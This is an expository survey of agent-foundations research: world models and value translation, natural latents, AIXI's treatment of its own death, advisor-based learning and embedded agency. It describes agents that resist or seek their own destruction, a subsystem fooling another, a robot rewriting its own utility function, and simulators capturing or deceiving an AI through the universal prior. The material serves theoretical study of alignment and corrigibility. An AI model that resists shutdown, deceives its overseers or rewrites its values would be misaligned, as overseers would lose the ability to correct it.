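John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar mismatch between a person and an AI that is trying to help. Wentworth treats the person as an ideal agent who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a), M]

Here M is the person's causal model of the world, X stands for the variables in it, and do(a) means that the person brings a about rather than learns that it happened. Most of the variables are latent, and the person cares about their true values, not her estimates of them. But the variables are part of her model and may not correspond to anything outside it, as in Wentworth's example of somebody who values the happiness of ghosts.

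Suppose a widow believes that her late husband's ghost will be content with probability 0.9 if she leaves his study as it was, and 0.4 if she rents it out. An AI that uses her model will advise her to leave the study alone, and will repeat all her other mistakes about the world. If the AI uses its own, better model, it will predict the rent correctly, but it will have no variable for the ghost's contentment, so that part of her utility function will have no input.

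She could rank the AI's proposed actions herself, but Wentworth sees several obstacles. She can't work out all the consequences of an action, and her model may predict them wrongly. The action may not even fit into her model, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model. The AI also can't infer her values from her behaviour, because her behaviour depends only on her estimates of the latent variables and gives no evidence of how she values things her choices don't affect.

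The "pointers problem" is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth doesn't expect every latent variable to have a counterpart, but he thinks "tree" does, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

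### The person's model as a prior

In a review published with *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy agrees that the question is important but notes that it is very similar to de Blanc's. She mainly criticizes the post for leaving out learning. She argues that people don't have one fixed model of the world, and that if they have one at all, it is better seen as a prior that they revise as evidence comes in. It is then less paradoxical for a utility function to refer to a model that turns out to be wrong, as long as the function applies to every hypothesis in the prior.

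Kosoy sketches how this could work. The agent has a permanent "ontological model", which contains the states on which its rewards are defined but only partly specifies how those states change. Every hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with an interpretation ι, which maps each of its states to a state of the ontological model. If r is the reward function on the ontological model, the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

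For example, the ontological model might contain a plant that is alive or dead, with a reward of 1 if it is alive. The model might also specify that dead plants stay dead, and that an unwatered plant survives the week with some probability between 0.1 and 0.9. One hypothesis could describe the plant's cells and give a survival probability of 0.3, while another describes its chemistry and gives 0.6. Each includes a rule for which arrangements of cells or chemicals count as a living plant. The agent can change its mind about which hypothesis is true without translating its utility function, because each hypothesis already includes the translation.

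The interpretation serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, but the agent doesn't have to construct it after a crisis. The drawback is that the ontological model never changes. If dead plants could in fact revive, no hypothesis in this agent's prior would be true. Similarly, the widow's ontological model would need to include a state with no ghost, and she would need to have given that state a value.

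Following Demski, Kosoy also argues that an AI given a person's utility function of this kind should use that person's prior too, since otherwise running the AI might not be rational from the person's point of view. She says the AI could still do better than a person who already acts almost optimally on the same prior, because it has different ways to act and observe. These include access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. She leaves open what such an agent could be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

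### Values that hold in every ontology

Kosoy's instrumental states, which describe a situation by what each policy would lead the agent to observe, avoid the need for a map. Any model that predicts the agent's observations determines the instrumental states, whether it is about atoms or quantum fields, so a reward defined on them carries over automatically. (Demski's proposal to evaluate events also avoids complete worlds, but it doesn't settle what the events in a new model are worth.)

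In the corridor, the designers would have to say which experiment they had in mind. One possible reward is the probability that the agent now sees the right end. Another is the probability that, if it kept stepping left, it would first see the left end on its third step. Both pick out location 4 in the old corridor. In the new one, the first reward picks out location 5, and the second still picks out location 4. De Blanc's method resolved this ambiguity by comparing predictions, but here the designers have to resolve it in advance.

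This approach excludes the widow's concern if a contented ghost would make no difference to anything she could observe. If she thinks that discontented ghosts slam doors, then listening for doors is an experiment, and the AI's model will predict the result. But the AI could then satisfy her by fixing the draughts. Only the sign that she associated with the ghost survives the change of model, and she might well say that she never cared about the sign itself.

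### When two models must share a variable

Some latent variables should carry over to a new world model without anyone defining them by an experiment. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when this is guaranteed. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts fully for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once its value is known.

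Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. She can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a "natural latent".

The exact case has a short proof. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Alice's latent from either and get the same answer, so given Bob's latent, Alice's is independent of itself. This can happen only if it has a single possible value, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's would have to be a function of each.

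Temperature is one of their examples, which is encouraging for de Blanc's physicist. In a gas at equilibrium, you can find the temperature by precisely measuring any sizeable part, and once you know the temperature, the remaining details of distant parts are roughly independent. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about these measurements and explains how they are connected, its latent variables must approximately determine the temperature, even if they don't include atoms.

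The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two answers nearly always agree, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

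Wentworth and Lorell think concepts usually converge in practice, and point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. But their theorem's guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and where one exists, the theorem doesn't give Alice a way to find it inside Bob's model. It also requires the agents to agree about the observables. De Blanc's two corridor models have different numbers of steps from one end to the other, so the theorem can't apply to those observations.

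A variable can also carry over without satisfying the conditions. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If they left your name off, you might never find out, because hardly anything else would be different. So the engraving isn't redundant in the way temperature is, but a better theory of physics could presumably still describe it.

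Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this kind of result to models with many latent variables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains that, for every group of observations, the theory adds up the information in all the variables that contribute to that group. This total can't be less than the information in the observations. If the two are equal for every group, the model is a perfect condensation. In any two perfect condensations of the same data, each latent variable, taken together with the more general ones above it, determines its counterpart in the other model.

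The summary illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is perfect on the full set but does badly on most small subsets, because it needs the whole sequence to account for a few late points. A model with variables for the centres of the clusters and groups, and for the clusters' shared shape, is close to perfect on most subsets, but falls short because a single point reveals its cluster's centre only roughly. Eisenstat has a weaker theorem for such imperfect cases, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the "objectivity theorem". The agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement in the perfect case, with a single latent shared by all the observations.

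It is less clear how many of the things people value are variables of this kind. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth writes that we can learn a lot from natural latents about what information must pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it or about the laws that relate the variables. A commenter on that post doubts that the approach will extend to human values, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work and be less natural for an AI. An AI that predicts people well would probably still need some representation of what they find funny. But the theorems would guarantee a translation only if people's concept of humour met the theorems' conditions, and nobody has shown that it does.

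## How can an agent value what happens after it stops observing?

An agent that adopts a new world model can keep checking it against what it observes. Death ends the agent's observations, but the things it cares about may continue to exist. Kosoy's example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is a robot bodyguard whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. When assassins shoot at this person, the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. The bullets will destroy the robot, but this may give the person time to escape or somebody else time to stop the assassins.

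Suppose the person survives with probability 0.9 if the robot steps in front of the bullets, and 0.2 if it takes cover. With a world-based utility of 1 if the person survives and 0 otherwise, stepping forward has an expected utility of 0.9 and taking cover 0.2, so the robot steps forward. If the utility is instead 1 only when the robot later sees the person alive, stepping forward has an expected utility of 0, because the robot is destroyed and can't see anything afterward. Taking cover still has an expected utility of 0.2, so the robot takes cover, and it would do so even if the person then had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

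This case is harder than a taped lens or a plant behind a shed, where the agent could still find out the truth, for example by removing the tape or walking round the shed. After the robot is destroyed, it can't run any more experiments.

### Predictions that stop

Some programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output, either because they halt or because they run forever without printing anything more. AIXI has to include these programs because no algorithm can identify all of them.

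As a result, AIXI's predictions may add up to less than one. Suppose its camera can show only green or brown, and its programs together give green a probability of 0.5 and brown 0.3. The remaining 0.2 belongs to programs that produce no next observation. In general, after a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

L(ha) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | ha)

where ν(e | ha) is the probability of receiving e, an observation and its reward, at the next step.

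*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this quantity as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent in this framework is a rule that turns a history into an action. If no new observation arrives, the rule gets no further input, and the agent never acts again.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares this with a more explicit description of death, in which the agent receives the same observation and a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does. The paper proves that every policy has the same value under both descriptions. AIXI therefore behaves as if every step after its death had a reward of 0, although nobody chose that number.

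### Subtracting 3 from every reward

Wyeth and Hutter show how much this hidden zero matters with a "perilous environment", in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1.

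An agent that always takes the safe action gets

1 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always takes the risky one has a chance of only 2⁻ᵗ of receiving the reward at step t. Its expected total is

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3

so the safe policy is better.

If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one gives −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 · 1 = −2, and the risky policy is worth −1 · 1/3 = −1/3. The agent now prefers the risky policy, although the environment works as before.

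In an ordinary problem, where the agent never dies, subtracting 3 would lower the value of every policy by 3 and leave their order unchanged. Here it lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 but that of the risky one by only 1, because the agent expects to be dead for two thirds of the total weight, and the subtraction doesn't apply to that part. To restore the original preference, the designers would have to subtract 3 from the reward for being dead as well. The risky policy would then be worth −1/3 − 3 · 2/3 = −7/3, which is again 1/3 less than the safe one.

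Martin and colleagues prove more general results for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore treats death as the worst possible outcome, and one with rewards between −1 and 0 treats it as the best.

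Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a shutdown condition. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it would be difficult to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The theory does not help with this, because an agent that assigns a value of 0 to every step after its death has no reason to prefer a quiet shutdown to one that destroys the building.

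### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

Experience also misleads AIXI about its own chance of dying. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Both predict the same observations for as long as it lives, but under one of them, every step carries a 10% risk of death. Under the risky hypothesis, the probability of surviving 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the agent survives them, its probability for that hypothesis falls from 50% to about 0.5%.

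The update is correct by Bayes' rule, but it can go in only one direction, because the agent can't learn from its own death, which would be evidence for the risky hypothesis. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI's history gets longer, the probability of death it assigns to the actions it takes approaches 0, whatever the true probability is.

AIXI won't necessarily come to think it can survive anything. In one example environment, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. The bodyguard is in a similar position, because it can survive many assignments without learning anything directly about what follows its own destruction.

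### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops may describe a world in which the agent's history ends, or it may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. A program can also represent the agent's destruction without stopping, by predicting that the screen will stay blank forever and that actions will have no effect. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified.

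If missing probability represents ignorance, the missing 0.2 in the camera example could belong to either picture. The probability of green is then somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent has a set of possible probability distributions. One way to evaluate an action is to calculate its expected utility under every distribution in the set and take the lowest result, which in this setting is the Choquet integral. If green is worth 1 and brown is worth 0, the result is 0.5, because the worst case assigns all the missing probability to brown.

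Another method is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the other probabilities until they add up to one. Green then has a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The three methods give the following values in the perilous environment.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
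| Ignorance, worst case (Choquet) | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Ignorance, scaled up | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Under both ignorance methods, the agent prefers the risky policy before and after the rewards change, even though the Choquet integral is supposed to be pessimistic. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the integral's worst case is that the agent lives on and receives 1 at every step. If the programs that stop represent death, this assumption is dangerously optimistic.

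The result would be different if a reward of 0 were possible. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when rewards are never negative and include 0, the Choquet integral gives the same value as the death reading, because the worst continuation is to receive nothing from then on. The risky policy would be worth 2/3 again. After the subtraction, the worst possible reward would be −3 and the risky policy would be worth −7/3, so the agent would prefer the safe policy both before and after the subtraction. The agent's choice can therefore depend on which rewards the designers list as possible, including rewards it never receives.

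Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-motivated way to scale up the probabilities.

### General utilities for histories that end

The same paper lets designers replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to every history, finite or infinite. Such a function may have no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once for an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step on which it presses. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting another step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

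An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. The button's reward isn't continuous, because an arbitrarily late press can still add almost 1.

Their computability result favours the Choquet integral. Suppose programs can approximate both a continuous utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true values. Then a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This can fail when histories that end are assigned other values.

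The reason is roughly that someone who runs AIXI's programs for longer sees more of them produce output, but she can never be sure that a silent one has stopped for good. The Choquet integral counts silence as the worst continuation, so new output can only raise her estimate. If silence is instead counted as death, with a value of 0, and all other rewards are negative, new output can lower her estimate.

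This doesn't make AIXI computable, because even when estimates rise towards the true value, we may not be able to tell how close they are. Wyeth also describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs.

A more general utility function is an improvement for the bodyguard, because the designers can give a high value to a history that ends with the robot blocking the bullets. They can also make this value depend on what the robot saw beforehand. Suppose there is a door behind the person. If the door is open and the robot steps in front of the bullets, the person has a 0.9 chance of surviving. If it is locked, the assassins will shoot again, and the chance is 0.1. If the robot takes cover instead, the chance is 0.2 in either case. The designers could assign 0.9 to histories in which the robot sees an open door and then dies blocking the bullets, and 0.1 to histories in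 which it sees a locked door and dies the same way.

These utilities are still functions of histories, so they can't depend on whether the person escapes. The 0.9 is a forecast that someone has to make, and AIXI's beliefs don't supply it in any obvious way. A program that stops producing output when the robot is destroyed might still be simulating the person, but AIXI uses only the program's output.

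### Kosoy's options for the world after death

Kosoy's theory of imperceptible rewards assumes that the sequence of actions and observations never ends, so the theory in its current form doesn't cover death. She considers four ways to include death.

The simplest approach is to introduce a special observation that the agent never receives before death and always receives afterwards. But rewards in her theory attach to instrumental states, which are defined by what the agent would observe under each policy. A dead agent observes the same thing whatever happens in the world, so death is a single instrumental state with a fixed reward. If that reward is above 0.2, the robot bodyguard will step in front of the bullets whether the door is open or locked. If it is below 0.2, the robot will take cover in both cases. A reward that also depends on the history could distinguish the two cases only if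 the robot had seen the door.

Alternatively, the agent could expect to become a kind of ghost that still observes the real world but can't affect it. Different events after its death would then lead to different observations, which could have different rewards. Kosoy points out that a preference for simple programs might produce such expectations. If an AI watches a room through a camera, a simple program for predicting the video might keep generating pictures of the room for the time after somebody switches the AI off. She considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. For instance, the bodyguard's camera may be on the body that the bullets destroy, and the simplest continuation of its video could well be a black screen.

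A third option is to allow many dead states that all produce the same blank observation but have different rewards. The person is alive in some of them and dead in others, so the robot can compare 0.9 with 0.2 and step forward, as it did with the world-based utility above. However, as with the hidden coin, Kosoy's guarantees of learning no longer apply. We could still require the robot to act as well as possible given its prior beliefs. Kosoy considers this requirement too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and also too strong, because the necessary calculations are intractable.

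I think this drawback is smaller for the robot bodyguard than it sounds, because while it is alive it can learn how bullets travel, how fast people run and what happened when other bodyguards died.

### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy's remaining option is to give the agent an advisor. Her regret bound for imperceptible rewards excludes traps, which are permanent setbacks, and death is usually a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why no agent can learn to avoid every trap by itself. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b even once reduces all later rewards to 0. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by taking an action that might reduce all its later rewards to 0, so no algorithm does well in both environments.

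In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a minimum chance of choosing the best long-term action. If every action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random is good enough, although an agent that always delegated to that advisor would perform badly.

The agent considers several hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. As in Kosoy's algorithm for imperceptible rewards, it draws one at random and acts on it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe as long as one of these hypotheses is true, because the advisor never does anything unsafe. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

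Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per step approaches 0 as it looks further ahead. Looking 16 times as far ahead halves the bound on regret per step and roughly doubles the number of times the agent may need to delegate. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state and that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite.

To apply this to death, Kosoy proposed dividing the hidden states into living and dead ones. Nothing the agent did would affect what happened after its death, and it could never return to life. The dead states could have any rewards, but the agent would have to be able to estimate the rewards in living states by a safe experiment. She thought an agent with an advisor could plausibly learn to do well under assumptions like these, but left the proof for later work.

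The bodyguard robot can't avoid traps just by avoiding its own destruction, because taking cover is also irreversible if the person dies. The rewards of the dead states determine which of the two is the trap, and the robot relies on the advisor for information about them. If the advisor wrongly believes that the person will escape through a door that is actually locked, the robot may sacrifice itself without saving the person.

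Kosoy also concludes that an agent will help with its own shutdown if the advisor would respond to a delegated decision by switching it off, and the agent's possible reward functions allow for this being the right choice. The agent can't avoid this by building another agent to carry on its work, because creating one may be irreversible and so also needs the advisor's approval.

Kosoy also speculates that people learn from those around them what is worth dying for. On this model, individuals can sacrifice themselves for others, but humanity as a whole can't learn that it ought to sacrifice itself, because there is nobody outside it to learn from. She finds this restriction intuitive.

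### Rewards that don't begin with observations

All four options are attempts to start with an agent's stream of observations and account for what happens after it ends. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory Kosoy mentioned in her reply to Demski, starts with the universe instead. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that an agent's rewards in this theory depend on which computations the universe runs. The processes in a person's brain count as computations, so the person's life after the bodyguard is destroyed can matter to the bodyguard in the same way as the person's life before.

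An earlier version of the theory required that running more computations never make things worse. This would have made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, so the robot could never have judged a world full of suffering worse than no world at all. The 2025 post replaces the definitions that led to this requirement. The robot's designers would still have to specify which computations make up the life of the person it protects and how much each computation is worth.

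## What changes when the agent is part of the world it evaluates?

A robot that looks after a plant is part of the same physical world as the plant, and so are its camera, memory and utility function. People can read, copy or damage them, and accidents can damage them too. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in this position "embedded", in contrast to AIXI, which acts on its environment from outside. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

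### Where observations begin

An observation-only utility function requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, because something has to count as the agent's input. AIXI's definition supplies this boundary, but a robot's designers have to choose one, because physics doesn't determine it. The input could be the light at the lens, the signal in the cable or a number in a memory register. A photograph over the lens changes all three, but a false signal spliced into the cable leaves the light unchanged. If the designers choose the register, their utility function is formally world-based, because the register is part of the world, although the function concerns only a tiny part of the world.

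World-based utilities have a different problem. An agent smaller than its world can't store a complete model of it, so every hypothesis it considers may be false. Even so, if a Bayesian agent gives some hypothesis a prior probability of p, its total prediction loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/p) bits, however long it runs. For a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

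But this guarantee covers only predictions of observations. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its estimates of latent variables may be bad, and a utility function over the world depends on those variables. A false model could predict every camera picture well and still be wrong about the plant behind the shed. That mistake wouldn't matter to an agent that values only observations. But such an agent isn't guaranteed to act well either, because the existing proofs that AIXI acts well also assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

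### Knowing one's own decision

The formula for expected utility depends on a conditional probability:

P(x | a) = P(x and a) / P(a)

An embedded agent that knows its own program may be certain that it will water the plant. It then assigns probability 0 to using the photograph, so the formula requires dividing by 0.

Agents that reason by logical proof can make a worse mistake. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Suppose it found a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0. It would take the $5. Both claims would then be true, the second because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent can prove that a proof of these claims would make them true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the claims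 themselves. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Designers could make the agent occasionally act at random so that it learns what its other options lead to. But an action can have different results when it is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone interviewing for a security guard job with an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire somebody who steals as a policy. These difficulties concern the probabilities in the formula, so they arise whether utility is defined over observations or over the world.

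### Would an agent rewrite its utility function?

Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent would never choose to change its own utility function. He represents the agent's program as a policy π that takes a history h and returns both an action a′ and the program π′ that will make the next choice. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

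where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent picks the action and the successor program with the highest value according to its present u and ρ. If keeping its program is among the best options, it keeps it.

Hibbard's proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some other program would be strictly better than staying the same. Then the other program must do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, the agent's present program would choose the best available action and successor, and the available options include whatever the other program would choose, so the other program can't do better.

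This result holds for any utility function over histories, so the observation-only agent that tapes up a photograph would also keep its utility function. The result also doesn't prevent learning. Hibbard points out that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, so it doesn't have to use a worse predictor's forecasts to judge a better one.

The proof assumes that γ is constant. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which counts the next m steps equally, shows why this matters. If each step is a day and m is 2, then on Monday it cares about Tuesday and Wednesday, but on Tuesday it cares about Wednesday and Thursday. On Monday it may therefore want to stop its later self from giving up rewards on Tuesday and Wednesday to get more on Thursday. This conflict would arise even if the agent were not embedded in the world.

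Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which is hard to ensure for a physical machine. Everitt and colleagues needed a similar assumption for their results on tampering with reward functions. In an invented example, a robot's plant has a 0.5 chance of surviving a drought. A neighbour will lend his hose only to robots that also value his roses, and he inspects their code to check. The hose would raise the plant's chance to 0.9, but the time spent on the roses would lower it to 0.8. The robot rewrites itself because its present utility function gives 0.8 to doing so and 0.5 to staying as it is. If others can write to the program, the proposition still describes what the agent would choose, but they may change the utility function anyway. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent may be unable to stop others from corrupting it.

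His remaining explicit assumption is that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement. In his framework no strict improvement exists, because the agent already finds the best option among all programs. A physical agent can't do this. Its utility function takes up memory and time, and a rougher version might let it compare more plans. If the agent uses the exact function to estimate the value of each choice, and gets 0.80 for keeping the exact version and 0.85 for installing the rougher one, it has a good reason to switch.

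The agent would then have to trust a successor whose decisions it can't work out in advance. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route to a new city without planning every step on foot. They describe two ways formal versions of this trust can fail. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason can put a task off forever, since it always expects to do it later. When they wrote, the available results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough score.

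An agent's parts can also conflict. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple design in which one part tries to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. A utility function over the world wouldn't prevent this, because the second part would judge its success by the beliefs it had corrupted.

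### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only the observations and rewards that follow. An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have its hypotheses predict the actions too, as if one program produced the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

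In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions are evidence about the world, because a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts them correctly. Suppose a robot's plant has either good soil or poor soil, with equal probability. It will rain, so the plant survives with probability 0.9 in good soil and 0.3 in poor soil, whether or not the robot waters it. Watering reduces utility by 0.05. The robot's hypotheses also assign a probability of 0.9 to the robot watering the plant if the soil is good and 0.3 if it is poor.

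| | Chance of good soil if it waters | Value of watering | Chance of good soil if it doesn't | Value of not watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIXI | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Joint AIXI | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Joint AIXI waters the plant because watering would be evidence that the soil is good, even though watering doesn't help the plant. This follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the world. If a robot already understood why it tends to water in good soil, it might learn nothing more about the soil from watering, and the two agents would then agree.

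Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct responses so far falls towards 0, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to them stays above a fixed positive number. This happens because joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, and no computable hypothesis predicts every action in this sequence correctly.

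The proof uses adversarially chosen actions, though, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. They also show that if joint AIXI compensates for programs that stop by scaling up its next-symbol probabilities to sum to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops responding, whatever actions it takes. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

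Joint AIXI's underlying problem is that it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its own behaviour may not match any of them. Wyeth and Hutter favour fixing this with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. An AIXI with such an oracle can have hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself. It still needs unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own hardware or code.

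In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give agents beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, so their predictions converge to the truth even when several agents are learning about each other.

Meulemans and colleagues see the evidential link between action and world as an advantage. AI systems built from the same base model are likely to act alike, so an agent can learn something about the others from its own decision. A preference for simple hypotheses supports this reasoning, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents.

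Suppose two such agents play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that gives probability p to the other making the same choice expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. It expects more from cooperating if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always expects more from defecting.

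The soil example shows the risk in this reasoning. The agent's choice doesn't affect the soil, and it doesn't affect the other agent either if that agent has already chosen. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that two copies of one program can't choose differently, so it makes little sense to hold one copy's choice fixed while varying the other's. This argument is more convincing for exact copies than for agents that are only similar.

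An agent's values don't change just because it predicts its own actions. Joint AIXI still maximises the reward in its input, so it could know exactly where it is in the world and still value only that reward.

### One history in several places

Suppose technicians copy a robot's memory into three identical bodies. They put one body in front of a living plant and the other two in front of dead ones. Before opening its eyes, each robot knows all this and has the same history. What probability should it assign to seeing green?

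The robots know that the world contains one living plant and two dead ones. But the history is about to continue in two different ways, so ρ(green | h) also depends on how much weight each body gets. Weighting the bodies equally gives 1/3, while a robot that cared only about the original body might give a different answer. An observation-only utility needs a rule for weighting the bodies and a rule for whether to add the copies' rewards together, whereas a world-based utility can depend directly on the number of living plants.

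The rule also affects beliefs about which world is real. Suppose technicians flip a fair coin to decide whether to make one copy or nine, and destroy the original either way. A copy that wakes up and gives each possible copy equal weight will put the probability of nine copies at 0.9. If it gives the two worlds equal weight, it will put the probability at 0.5. Philosophers disagree about which is right.

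An agent's choice can depend heavily on the probability it assigns to being in a simulation. In an invented example, an agent believes with probability 0.9 that it is in a simulation. Act A earns a reward only in the simulation, and act B earns one only outside it. If the agent's utility is 1 for receiving a reward and 0 otherwise, A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B has an expected utility of 0.1.

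Now suppose the agent values living plants in the world outside. If it is outside, B will secure 1,000 of them. If it is in a simulation, the people running the simulation will grow 10 real plants in return for A.

| Utility function | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| World-based, simulators deliver 10 plants | 9 | 100 |
| World-based, simulators deliver 200 plants | 180 | 100 |

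The world-based agent chooses B when the simulators offer 10 plants, even though it thinks it is probably in a simulation. It switches to A when 0.9 times the offer exceeds 100, which takes at least 112 plants. Simulators can therefore influence either agent, but they have to give the world-based agent something it values, while they can influence the observation-only agent just by changing a number.

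### Simulators who want something

Several writers have argued that somebody might run such simulations to influence an agent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called one version "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation could change its behaviour to please the simulators, even if there aren't any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued that distant superintelligences could arrange for an AI's most probable environment to be one they control. In 2016, Paul Christiano made a related argument about the universal prior, the weighting of programs that AIXI uses. Some simple programs describe universes in which civilisations arise. Those civilisations might predict our world accurately for a while to gain the trust of anyone who uses the prior, and then give false predictions at an important moment. This version applies even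 to a system that only makes predictions and has no utility function.

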